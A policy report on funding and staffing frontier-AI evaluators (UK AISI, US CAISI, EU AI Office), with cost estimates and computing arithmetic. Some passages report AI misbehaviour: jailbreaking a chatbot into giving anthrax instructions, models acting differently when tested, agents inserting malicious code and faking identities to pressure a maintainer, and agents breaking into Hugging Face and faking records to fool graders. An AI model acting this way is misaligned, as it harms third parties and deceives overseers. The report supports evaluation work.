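# Staffing and funding a regulator able to evaluate frontier AI

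## What would the body have to do, and what exists today?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build these models and do most of the safety testing themselves. In November 2023 the British government announced an institute to do some of that testing, and other governments followed. These structured tests, usually called evaluations, examine what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. A tester might check whether a chatbot will give a user instructions for making a biological weapon, or whether an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools with little supervision) can break into a company's network.

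Three public bodies matter most. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models but does not regulate them. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests models under voluntary agreements. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

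The size of such a body and who should pay for it remain unsettled. Most of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that make them, and those companies also hold the models and much of the computing power. A public body has to work closely with them to do its job well, but that can weaken its independence. If it relied on the government for everything instead, whoever holds office could put pressure on the testers.

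### The work of an evaluation

The body would need access to the model, ideally before public release (pre-deployment access), when the company can still fix it or hold it back. An ordinary customer's chat window is enough for some tests, but a tester who wants to know what a model could do for an attacker who had got past its safeguards needs a copy with the safeguards off. Developers frequently hand over such copies, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a notice from May 2026. But AISI's researchers receive no information on how companies train the top models, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). A tester who does not know what was in the training data cannot easily tell whether a model solved a problem or reproduced an answer from that data. Access also requires non-testing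 staff, such as lawyers to negotiate the agreements and security officers to protect what the companies hand over.

The body would then have to build the tests. One test used by the AI Security Institute (AISI) is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. Building such a test requires a realistic network, people who know how real intrusions work, and a measure of human performance, since a model's score means little without one. Tests also become outdated as models improve. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put models' average success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks at 50%, up from just over 10% in early 2024. By May 2026, AISI was reporting that the length of cyber tasks models could complete on their own was doubling every few months, and that the doubling had sped up. A test that separates strong models from weak ones this year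 may not do so next year, so a testing body has to keep building new ones.

A public body can get some of this work from outside. In October 2026 Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, published a chemistry test called DualChem through a partnership with CAISI. The test is meant to help government agencies judge the risk from models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Such outside help saves staff time, but the body still needs a chemist who can tell whether the test is any good.

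Evaluators need the most skill for elicitation, which means using tools, prompts and repeated attempts to get a model to show its full ability in a test. Testing safeguards takes closely related skills. In May 2026, The New York Times watched four AISI experts ask a chatbot for the ingredients of anthrax, which it refused to give. They then used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and equipment with step-by-step instructions. The same team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours.

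If the team had been smaller, or had stopped after an afternoon of simple requests, it would have recorded a refusal and the model would have looked safe. When elicitation is weak because a tester runs out of time, computing power or ideas, the tester tends to underestimate the model's capabilities or overestimate the strength of its safeguards. This is worse than a backlog, because an underfunded body keeps issuing results that are falsely reassuring.

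Running the tests is partly automatic, but interpreting the results is less so. A model may fail because a tool broke halfway through, or succeed by finding the answer key. It may also behave differently because it has detected that it is being tested, a possibility that AISI studies as a separate research topic. Staff have to go through records of what the model did and decide which explanation fits, often quickly. In April 2026, Anthropic announced its Mythos model but kept it from the public over fears about its hacking ability. AISI released its findings on the model six days later.

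A public body may have to judge the company's evidence as well as produce its own. The company may present that evidence in a safety case, a written argument that a model is safe enough to release in a particular way. For example, it might argue that its model cannot help anyone make a pathogen because the model failed a set of laboratory-planning tasks. The reviewer has to ask whether those tasks resembled what an attacker would need, how hard the company tried to get the model to complete them, and what other safeguards would prevent a disaster if the company were wrong. Reviewing a safety case is cheaper than testing everything from scratch, but it requires a reviewer who has run evaluations and knows how they go wrong.

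The last job is following up incidents, including those that occur during the body's own testing. In August 2026, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reported that AISI had found evidence that agents built on Anthropic and OpenAI models had tried to insert malicious code into an open-source software project during its routine testing. The agents had also created fake online identities to press the project's maintainer into approving the code. Anyone who runs capable agents needs engineers to contain them and investigators who can reconstruct what the agents did and decide whom to tell.

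### Institutes, regulators and private evaluators

Few bodies do all of this, and they need different people depending on which parts they take on.

A testing institute is mostly a research laboratory. It hires machine-learning engineers and specialists in cyber security, biology and chemistry, and has little need for prosecutors because it doesn't prosecute anyone. AISI, the clearest example, has no legal power to make a company share a model and depends on the companies' goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*).

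To use its legal powers, a regulator needs investigators, lawyers, and case officers whose files will hold up when a company with a very large legal budget appeals. It also needs engineers, though perhaps fewer, because it can order a company to produce evidence and hire outsiders to check it. But it needs at least some technical staff of its own, or it will not know what to ask for or when an answer is evasive.

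Private evaluators, such as Apollo Research in Britain, are companies or nonprofits that test models by agreement with developers. Their technical staff look much like an institute's, and they can often hire faster and pay more. But they have no public authority, and a developer that dislikes their findings can take its next model to another evaluator.

A government could combine these by giving an institute legal powers or by having a regulator contract out the testing. Either choice changes the staffing needs considerably. An estimate of what "an AI regulator" costs is of little use unless it is clear which of these jobs it covers.

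### Capacity, independence and who pays

Capacity here means enough skilled staff, access and computing power to do the jobs above. Independence means freedom from both the companies and the government of the day, and a body can be independent of one but not the other.

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator loses its independence from the companies it oversees and drifts toward serving the industry instead of the public. It can happen without bribery, because officials may come to share the industry's view of what is reasonable, rely on it for all their information, or hope to work in it one day.

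The leadership of the AI Security Institute (AISI) shows how hard it is to separate capacity from the risk of capture, because the industry experience that qualifies people to run such a body would also worry an outsider concerned about capture. AISI describes its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, as a former head of OpenAI's governance team, and says that its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Its chair, the investor Ian Hogarth, was an early backer of Anthropic and sold his stake after joining AISI to avoid a conflict of interest.

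Where the money comes from affects both kinds of independence. There are four main sources:

- An appropriation is money that a legislature votes to an agency, usually each year. The companies have no direct hold on it. Politicians do.
- A user fee is a charge that a company pays a regulator for a particular service, such as reviewing an application. Income rises and falls with the number of applications.
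- A levy, which some regulators call an assessment, is a compulsory charge on all regulated firms that covers a regulator's running costs. A firm owes it whether or not it has anything under review.
- Payment by the tested company means that the developer hires the evaluator itself. Unlike a firm paying a user fee, it can usually choose who does the testing.

AISI, CAISI and the AI Office all run on public budgets today. AI companies still contribute in kind, since a free early copy of a model is valuable to a tester. In October 2026 the British government announced a new AI Biosecurity Lab, separate from AISI and supported by up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). That maximum is about three times AISI's annual budget.

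### The UK AI Security Institute

AISI, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, is among the largest and best-funded government testers. It reports funding of £66 million per financial year. It also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing, but it does not own the machines, so their value should not be counted in its budget. The New York Times reports £360 million of government backing, which would be between five and six years of funding at £66 million a year.

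HM Treasury's October package includes an additional £120 million for AISI's testing and research and for developing technical standards. This would bring the annual budget to about £106 million if the Treasury spreads the money over three years, or £90 million if it spreads it over five.

AISI probably had a little over 100 technical staff in mid-2026. Its parent department, DSIT (2026), reported in its July annual report that AISI had grown to over 100 technical staff. Two months earlier, the New York Times had counted roughly 100 employees in all. These figures don't quite fit, since AISI also employs people in policy, operations and strategy, so its total staff would presumably be larger than its technical staff.

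By the time of the department's report, that staff had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, or about one a month since the institute began. AISI found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested, according to The New York Times. The institute also wrote Inspect, a free software framework for running evaluations, which several other national institutes and independent evaluators now use. Much of the research is shared only with certain government agencies and companies. The UK government says the findings inform day-to-day dealings with AI companies, national security partners and other governments.

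AISI's weak point is access. The department's report lists agreements with the major frontier developers, and AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing. But in September 2026, according to press reports cited in an opinion piece by Cavanaugh and Camilleri, the White House asked the American companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that AISI should put less weight on pre-release testing and more on building up a British industry of private evaluators. Whether or not they are right, AISI's money and talent were of little use for testing new American models during the delay, because it had no legal power to insist on access.

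### The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

CAISI does similar work with a fraction of the funding. By October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but most documents on its budget and agreements use the old name.

For 2026, Congress directed "no less than" $55 million to NIST's AI research and measurement, including "up to" $10 million to expand the work through CAISI, according to the text quoted by Federal Budget IQ. This wording sets a minimum for NIST's AI work as a whole but only a maximum for the CAISI portion. Advocates tend to leave out this distinction. For example, a letter from the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and many co-signatories describes the $10 million as allocated to the center. A loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances federal agencies'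 technology projects, has supplemented the appropriation.

For fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, the administration asked to increase CAISI's budget from $11.0 million to $28.0 million, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a presentation from NIST's budget and planning directors. The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, and the House's version of the bill would cut them slightly further, to $725.4 million. CAISI's additional $17 million would therefore have to come from other laboratory work.

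Congress had not settled the matter by mid-November. The Senate's version, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), was still a draft when staff printed it on 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year. The committee had yet to amend it and vote on it, a step called markup. CAISI's legal footing is also unsettled. In June the House science committee advanced a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte that would write the center into law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Authorisation only permits the spending, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

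By 5 May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, and had signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier ones. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part. CAISI's 40 evaluations on about $10 million can't be compared with AISI's 30 models on £66 million to judge which is more efficient, because CAISI counts evaluations while AISI's parent department counts models. One model can go through several evaluations, and an evaluation can take an afternoon or a month.

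The center appears to have little independence from the government of the day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to co-manage it in about April 2026, and in October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story, said that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' version of the story, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), describes a "tiny" division that has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Outsiders cannot easily check unpublished findings, though a tester's closeness to the president may help get its findings acted on.

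The center's workload could grow quickly. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary process in which companies would share models with the government 30 days before a broad release, and ruled out turning it into a licensing regime. OpenAI said no such process existed yet when the White House asked it to stagger a release later that month, according to the article *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. Semafor called the reviews "nominally voluntary". By August officials were finalising a process only for closed models, which their developers keep under tight control, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). Testing every major closed release within 30 days would be demanding for any tester, and especially for one with $10 million.

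### The European AI Office

Of the three, only the AI Office can compel anyone. Its enforcement powers over providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm WSGR, the office may demand information and documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require a provider to fix or reduce a risk, and in serious cases request that it restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The office may fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It can also fine a provider for refusing access. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

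The Act puts much of the testing burden on the companies. Providers of the most advanced models, those that may pose what the Act calls systemic risks, must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. The office's staff will therefore spend a good part of their time on evidence that others produced, so their job is closer to judging safety cases than to AISI's work. In the year before August, the office supported companies in applying the rules, received information from them and held what it calls technical compliance dialogues. It still prefers to start with those dialogues, and nobody yet knows how readily it will go beyond them.

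In spring 2026 the European Commission's AI Office had more than 140 staff. Over 40 of them worked in its AI safety unit, and most of those had technical backgrounds. The figures come from Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen, as reported by Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Virkkunen was replying to a member of the European Parliament who had asked, after the Mythos announcement, whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its own rules.

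By a later count, the two units closest to enforcement employed 71 people when the powers took effect, and the Commission expected to add about 40 posts across both during 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026). One unit covers regulation and compliance, and the other covers how the most advanced models handle risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. The second is probably the safety unit from Virkkunen's reply, in which case around 30 people were handling regulation and compliance. The new posts would enlarge the two units by more than half, but most of the first year of enforcement will have passed before all of them are filled.

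A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts will support the office and the national authorities, and the office has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The office has also opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers at AI companies. These channels cost little to set up, but somebody has to investigate each credible report.

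### American states, and the figures side by side

Two American states have passed laws on frontier AI. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the attorney general can seek penalties. New York's RAISE Act creates an office for frontier AI within the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator, funded by a levy on developers. Neither law requires the state to test models itself.

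The last row of the table shows one developer's spending for scale. OpenAI spent $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2025, according to figures that The Information obtained and Reuters relayed that October. Its spending is almost certainly higher now.

| Body | Money | Staff | Power over developers | Output | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | £66m a year, about $88m; a further £120m announced October 2026 | Over 100 technical staff, July 2026 | None; access by agreement | More than 30 models tested by July 2026 | AI Security Institute; DSIT; HM Treasury |
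| CAISI (US) | Up to $10m for fiscal 2026; request of $28m for 2027, undecided in mid-November 2026 | "Tiny", November 2026 | None; voluntary agreements | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 | Federal Budget IQ; Gates and Szakal; NIST; ABC News |
| AI Office (EU) | Part of the European Commission's budget | Over 140, with over 40 on AI safety, spring 2026; 71 in two main units, August 2026 | Information, model access, corrective measures, recall requests, fines | Compliance dialogues; enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 | Pisonero Hernández; Politis; WSGR |
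| OpenAI, for comparison | $6.7bn on research and development, first half of 2025 | | | | The Information |

OpenAI spends about $37 million a day. At that rate, it would spend AISI's annual budget in under two and a half days and CAISI's 2026 appropriation in less than seven hours. A tester doesn't need a budget as large as a developer's, because it doesn't have to train the models it tests. But a company this size could afford to pay for the testing, since a charge large enough to fund AISI several times over would be a very small share of its spending.

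## How many people and how much computing does the work take?

In May 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, published itemised cost estimates for two versions of CAISI. A limited CAISI, at $26 million a year, would run basic evaluations and write baseline standards. An equipped CAISI, at $84 million a year, could do everything the Trump administration asked of it in the July 2025 AI Action Plan. At the time CAISI was running on about $15 million a year, counting one year's share of its federal technology loan.

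IFP estimated how many posts each task in the plan would need by talking to people at evaluation organisations and comparing its results with staffing at AISI and similar bodies. It published enough of its inputs for a reader to reproduce most of the calculation.

### Rebuilding the $84 million

IFP's estimate starts with the cost of one staff member, about $350,000 a year. This is a salary of $195,200, the top of the highest ordinary federal pay grade in Washington, multiplied by 1.8 to cover benefits, space, equipment and administration. The multiplier comes from NIST's accounts for 2025, in which internal running costs were 1.78 times salaries.

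IFP then prices four workstreams. Dividing each by the all-in cost gives the number of posts:

| Workstream | Cost | Posts |
|---|---|---|
| Bring frontier AI expertise into government | $3.5m | 10 |
| Develop evaluations and standards | $24.6m | 70 |
| Monitor the field and run evaluations | $13.7m | 39 |
| Share findings, shape international standards, work with industry | $10.2m | 29 |
| Total | $52.0m | 148 |

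Every cost divides almost exactly into a whole number of posts, so IFP probably priced these workstreams as staff and nothing else.

The estimate then adds one support worker for every six to ten technical staff. For 148 technical staff, that means 15 to 25 more people, which brings the wage bill to between $57 million and $61 million. IFP adds 10% for other overheads, then 10% of that subtotal for contracts and grants and 8% for computing. The total is between $74 million and $79 million, which is $5 million to $10 million below the published figure.

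Working backward from $84 million gives about 184 posts, 36 of them in leadership and support, or one for every four other staff. IFP may have applied its ratio to several support teams separately. The gap is small compared with the other uncertainties, but $84 million pays for closer to 180 people than 150. The same method gives about 57 posts for the limited version.

### Are the staffing assumptions sound?

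IFP assumes a salary a third higher than the average the government plans to pay. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* requests 34 new posts at CAISI and lists a salary for each. Scientists and engineers would earn either $143,913 or $169,279, and the average across all 34 posts, including three support staff, is about $145,500. IFP uses the same salary for everyone, which it admits is too high for administrators and too low for senior technical hires.

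The total cost per post is still almost the same. NIST wants $16.05 million for its 34 posts, or about $472,000 each. IFP's model comes to about $456,000 each, including overheads, contracts and computing. NIST plans to pay people less and spend more on everything else. Salaries and benefits take up less than a third of the increase, and research contracts, outside services and equipment account for much of the rest. Since the two budgets divide the money differently but reach a similar cost per post, IFP's figure looks about right, though the number of posts the work needs is harder to check.

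The NIST request would bring CAISI's budget to $27 million, close to IFP's limited version (NIST's budget directors have elsewhere put the total at $28 million). With that money, NIST expects CAISI to publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027, rising to 12 a year from 2029. Without it, NIST expects four in 2027. These counts understate CAISI's output because it also does work that it doesn't publish, but they suggest that a limited CAISI could report publicly on about one model a month at best, too few to cover every frontier model.

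IFP's most doubtful assumption is that evaluations will run for many years before they need major changes, so that CAISI could hire heavily to build them and later move the builders to other work, such as running them. AISI's experience suggests otherwise. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos completed all of AISI's cyberattack simulations, including the 32-step attack on a corporate network, which an earlier version had completed in only three of ten attempts. If tests become outdated this fast, the 70 people in the largest workstream will never finish building them, and CAISI will have to find other staff for the work IFP hoped to move them to.

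The estimate also covers more than testing. Almost 40 of the 148 staff would advise the rest of government, run hackathons, attend standards meetings or work with industry. A testing institute with only the two workstreams that build and run evaluations, and support staff in proportion, would cost about $55 million to $62 million at IFP's rates. IFP's model doesn't include the legal and enforcement staff a regulator would have.

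### The comparison with Britain

IFP argues that $84 million is modest because the United States would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its government budget to AI evaluation as Britain does. The article doesn't give the British total it used, and the obvious one doesn't yield $850 million.

British public spending is roughly £1.3 trillion a year, so AISI's £66 million is about 0.005% of it. The same share of US federal spending, roughly $7 trillion, would be about $350 million. Britain's total includes schools and local services that American states and cities pay for, and adding state and local budgets would raise the American figure to something over $500 million, still well below $850 million.

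To get $850 million, the British budget would have to be about £540 billion, which is roughly what British departments spend on day-to-day services, excluding most benefits, state pensions and debt interest. If IFP used that figure, it compared part of the British budget with the whole American one. The result is about $220 million if the American budget excludes the same things and includes only the roughly $1.8 trillion that Congress votes each year.

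IFP is right that Britain spends far more on this relative to its size, but the multiple is between three and six times the equipped budget, not the ten that IFP's figure implies. The cost of testing a model also doesn't depend on the size of the country doing it, so a share of public spending is a poor guide to what the work needs.

### What Congress and Brussels have considered

Representative Jay Obernolte's bill to write CAISI into law would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. When the House science committee took up the bill in June, Obernolte called that level "insufficient" and offered, then withdrew, an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He told the committee that nobody could yet know exactly how much the center needed, Roll Call reported. He also withdrew an amendment to lift a cap on the number of technical experts the center could hire, because the right number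 was unclear too.

A month later, at a hearing covered in FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, he said the true figure would be "closer to $100 million a year". Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed that the center could use more money but did not name an amount. CAISI's funding for 2027 is still undecided. A stopgap law funds agencies until 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

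A wider discussion draft from June, *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), would also authorise $100 million for each of the fiscal years 2027 to 2029 and let the center charge fees to recover its costs. It would give the center 27 listed duties. Some are familiar, such as evaluating American and foreign models, but others have little to do with frontier testing, such as studying how AI could help the government fight fraud or listing occupations that deserve priority in training. CAISI would also license private auditors of AI companies, review their findings and pass possible violations to the attorney general. At IFP's prices, $100 million would pay for about 220 people. That is 35 more than in the equipped version, which is not many for a licensing system and a long list of extra studies.

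Europe's best-known staffing target comes from the think tank Pour Demain, which has recommended that the AI Office have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030 (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). That is more than twice the 71 staff of the two units closest to enforcement. The whole office had roughly 165 staff in August 2026, according to Forkast, but most of them do other work. Transformer warned in *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, written soon after the first rules on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, that even 160 people in the entire office might be too few.

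At IFP's cost per post, 160 supervisors would cost about $73 million a year, though European pay differs. The serious targets therefore fall in a fairly narrow range, about 160 to 220 people and $73 million to $100 million. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because people may be copying one another or choosing what sounds affordable. IFP checked its numbers against AISI, and Obernolte's $100 million followed IFP's article by a few weeks.

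### How much computing does a test use?

In the equipped version, the 8 per cent for computing is $5 million to $6 million a year. IFP does not explain how it derived this percentage, and evidence from 2026 casts more doubt on it than on any other part of the model.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. Three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI working out what the agents had done. They used roughly $400,000 worth of free model credits, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. If all three had worked full-time for the four weeks between their first visit and publication, their time would have cost about $81,000 at IFP's rates, or around a fifth of the value of the computing. IFP's model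 instead budgets about $11 for staff for every dollar of computing. Its whole computing allowance would cover 14 investigations of this size, with nothing left for ordinary testing.

This case was unusual. It involved more than a thousand very long records, and people spend free credits more readily than their own money. Routine tests can be far cheaper, and developers' pricing helps show by how much.

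Developers price their models by the token, a fragment of text somewhat shorter than a word, and charge more for output than for input. In a simple test, a model answers a question and a program marks the answer. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), which describes a shared repository of test results, estimates that 230,000 evaluations on a very cheap model would cost about $4,100, or less than two cents each.

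An agent uses more computing because it works in steps. At each step, the program usually resends the whole record of the task so far to the model. *Proof of Time* (2026), a test of how well models judge scientific ideas, found that raising the limit on an agent's messages from 15 to 30 or 50 often increased token use more than proportionately.

Developers reduce this cost by charging much less for text that their systems have recently processed and stored in a cache. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, *TraceBench* (2026) lists a price of $5 per million input tokens, or $0.50 if they come from the cache. In *Ask Now, Use Later* (2026), a study of long-running AI assistants, 64% of the tested agents' input came from the cache, which cut the agents' bill from $3,114 to $1,394.

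The caching discount explains why some of the AI Security Institute's (AISI's) long tests have been surprisingly cheap. With a limit of 50 million tokens, an average run cost about $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. According to Bowley's blog post *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, which draws on AISI's paper, AISI's best run with Opus 4.6 on the 32-step attack used 100 million tokens, took around 10 hours and cost about $80. Without caching, the input alone would have cost nearly $500. But Anthropic charges five times as much per token for Mythos, so a run of the same length would cost about $400.

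### A worked example

The yearly computing bill is the number of models, times the runs per model, times the tokens per run, times the price per token. If a tester gives each model 200 tasks and ten attempts at each, that makes 2,000 runs per model. Repeated attempts are necessary because an attacker needs only one success, and a model may fail a task nine times before succeeding.

The table uses three prices per million tokens. Opus 4.6 with caching costs about $0.80, going by AISI's run. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model, costs $1.35 at the peak rates listed in *Can AI Scientists Coordinate at Runtime?* (2026), with no caching and almost all of the tokens as input. Mythos would cost $4 with the same pattern of use as Opus. The last column replaces IFP's computing line with the new figure and leaves the rest of the $84 million budget unchanged.

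| Models a year | Tokens per run | Price per million tokens | Cost per model | Computing per year | Total budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 million | $0.80 | $16,000 | $0.2m | $78.5m |
| 36 | 10 million | $0.80 | $16,000 | $0.6m | $78.9m |
| 12 | 100 million | $0.80 | $160,000 | $1.9m | $80.2m |
| 12 | 100 million | $1.35 | $270,000 | $3.2m | $81.5m |
| 12 | 100 million | $4.00 | $800,000 | $9.6m | $87.9m |
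| 36 | 100 million | $4.00 | $800,000 | $28.8m | $107.1m |
| 12 | 1 billion | $4.00 | $8,000,000 | $96.0m | $174.3m |

IFP's allowance is generous for short tests. With 36 models a year, it comes to $79 a run, almost exactly the price of one long attempt with Opus 4.6. It would not cover a long attempt with Mythos, even if the regulator tested only a dozen models a year. The table also leaves out the computing that staff use to build tests, attack safeguards and investigate incidents.

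A tester can't save money by switching to a cheaper model, as an ordinary customer might, because it has to test the one the developer is about to release. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), which ran models on long research tasks in June and July 2026, found that the average cost per task, before caching discounts, was $3.90 with the cheapest model and $89.90 with Claude Opus 4.7, which also had the best results.

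People cost much more than computing in every row except the last, where runs are ten times as long as AISI's 100-million-token attempt and computing dominates the budget. Tripling the number of models from 12 to 36 would also add more to staff costs than to computing costs. The 39 people who monitor the field and run evaluations could give each of 12 models about three and a quarter person-years of work, but each of 36 models only about one. Keeping the same attention per model would take 78 more people, who would cost about $33 million with overheads and contracts, compared with $19 million for the extra computing at the Mythos price.

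### What could make the job bigger

Longer tasks are the most likely cause of a large rise in computing costs. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised a model's success rate by about the same number of percentage points. If a doubling added five points, for example, raising the success rate by 20 points would take four doublings, or 16 times as many tokens, and a $10 run would cost $160. AISI's results on the 32-step attack suggest that stopping early to save money is getting riskier. Older models such as GPT-4o stopped making progress early, so testers would have learned little by giving them more tokens, but newer models were still progressing rapidly after a million tokens.

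Results are also harder to interpret when models think about how testers will score them. The agents in the Hugging Face case wrongly believed that a grader would read the record of their work to check for cheating. They looked for ways to edit or fake that record, and some succeeded. METR found small faked passages in roughly 7% of the records it evaluated. If the records may be false, staff can't rely on the score or a quick reading of the record. They need to check both against other evidence, such as logs the agent can't access.

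Some of the riskiest uses of AI models now happen before release. One of the models involved in the attack was an internal OpenAI model that the public could not use. A body that tests only models about to be released would have missed it. Obernolte and Trahan's draft would require large developers to report to CAISI on catastrophic risks from using their models in-house, and would require the center's director to review every report. These reviews would be ongoing work that could not be planned around release dates, and IFP's cost model does not include them.

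### What could make it smaller

The simplest way to reduce the work is to share tests. Several agencies can use the same chemical or biological evaluation, and IFP already assumes that the departments of energy and homeland security will help build such evaluations. IFP also assigns few staff to tests of general ability, because companies run good ones themselves. A public repository such as the one in *Every Eval Ever* can save testers from repeating work on released models. It can't help with unreleased models, and testers have to keep their most sensitive tests private to keep them out of training data.

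AI could also do more of the testing. METR's team of three gave much of its analysis to AI agents because it could not otherwise have covered about 1,300 records in the time available. The agents were often unreliable, so the investigators had to allow for mistakes in their conclusions. The agents were also a large part of why the computing bill was so high. A regulator that used them heavily might need fewer than 180 people but spend several times IFP's 8% on computing. Its staff would have to be good enough to notice when the agents were wrong.

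The companies could supply the computing, as they did for METR. This costs them little, and OpenAI also raised its usual limits on how fast the investigators could use its models. Free computing would save less than 7% of the total in IFP's budget, but 27% in the case with 36 models at the Mythos price. The offer therefore becomes harder to refuse as testing gets more expensive. A body that planned its work around free credits would struggle if a company withdrew them.

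## Can a government hire and keep people able to test frontier models?

IFP estimates that an equipped CAISI would need roughly 180 people, and finding them may be harder than paying them. NIST recruits CAISI's technical staff under direct-hire authority, which lets a federal agency skip the usual ranking of applicants. It cites "a severe shortage of candidates", and gives the same reason in its advertisements for CAISI's cyber specialists.

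### What the jobs pay

At AISI, most offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, or about $87,000 to $195,000. Only senior leaders earn more, according to The New York Times. AISI reaches these salaries by adding an allowance to ordinary civil service pay. The AI Security Institute's August 2026 job advert, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, lists a base salary of £74,605 and a technical allowance of £70,395 at the top level. AISI also pays 28.97% of the base salary into a pension, or about £21,600 a year at that level. The allowance doesn't count toward the pension, so it costs AISI less than an equal rise in base pay.

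Most professional staff in the US government are on a pay scale called the General Schedule. By law, nobody on it can earn more than a fixed rate for senior political appointees. For 2026 that rate is $197,200, according to *Salary Table No. 2026-EX* (2026) from the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency.

The cap matters most in San Francisco, where CAISI has one of its two offices and competes directly with the AI companies for staff. The highest ordinary grade there starts at $184,950 and reaches the cap at the third of its ten steps, according to FEDweek's *Salary Table 2026-SF* (2026). OPM's *Salary Table 2026-SF* (2026) gives federal staff in the area 46.34% on top of base pay, so the top step would pay about $240,000 without the cap.

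NIST has its own system of pay bands, which gives managers more freedom to reward good work, but the ceiling for most staff is the same. In early 2026, NIST's advert for a CAISI post, *Research Engineer/Scientist, Agent Security*, offered $121,785 to $197,200. A few senior scientific posts can pay up to $228,000 if the agency has a certified appraisal system, according to OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-SL/ST* (2026). IFP recommends these posts for CAISI's team leads and senior researchers.

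NIST doesn't plan to pay even the ordinary maximum salary to most of the people it wants to hire next. Its budget request sets salaries for new scientists and engineers about $28,000 to $53,000 below that maximum. Raising all 31 to the maximum would add $0.9 million to $1.7 million a year in salaries, which is small compared with the $16 million NIST has requested for the expansion.

The European AI Office pays less. In 2025 it advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, according to Transformer, though EU staff pay very little tax on their salaries. The Commission hires many outside specialists as contract agents, who have separate, lower pay grades, or as temporary agents, who share the grades of permanent officials. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that the rigid pay scales make it hard to recruit people from companies.

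No public salary can match what the top AI companies pay technical staff. Transformer reported that these employees can easily earn packages worth $1 million or more a year, and that a few have received hundreds of millions. Much of this comes as stock. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and, the New York Times reported in May 2026, could soon be worth $900 billion. An early employee's $100,000 of stock at the first valuation would be worth about $22 million at the second, before accounting for dilution from shares since sold to new investors.

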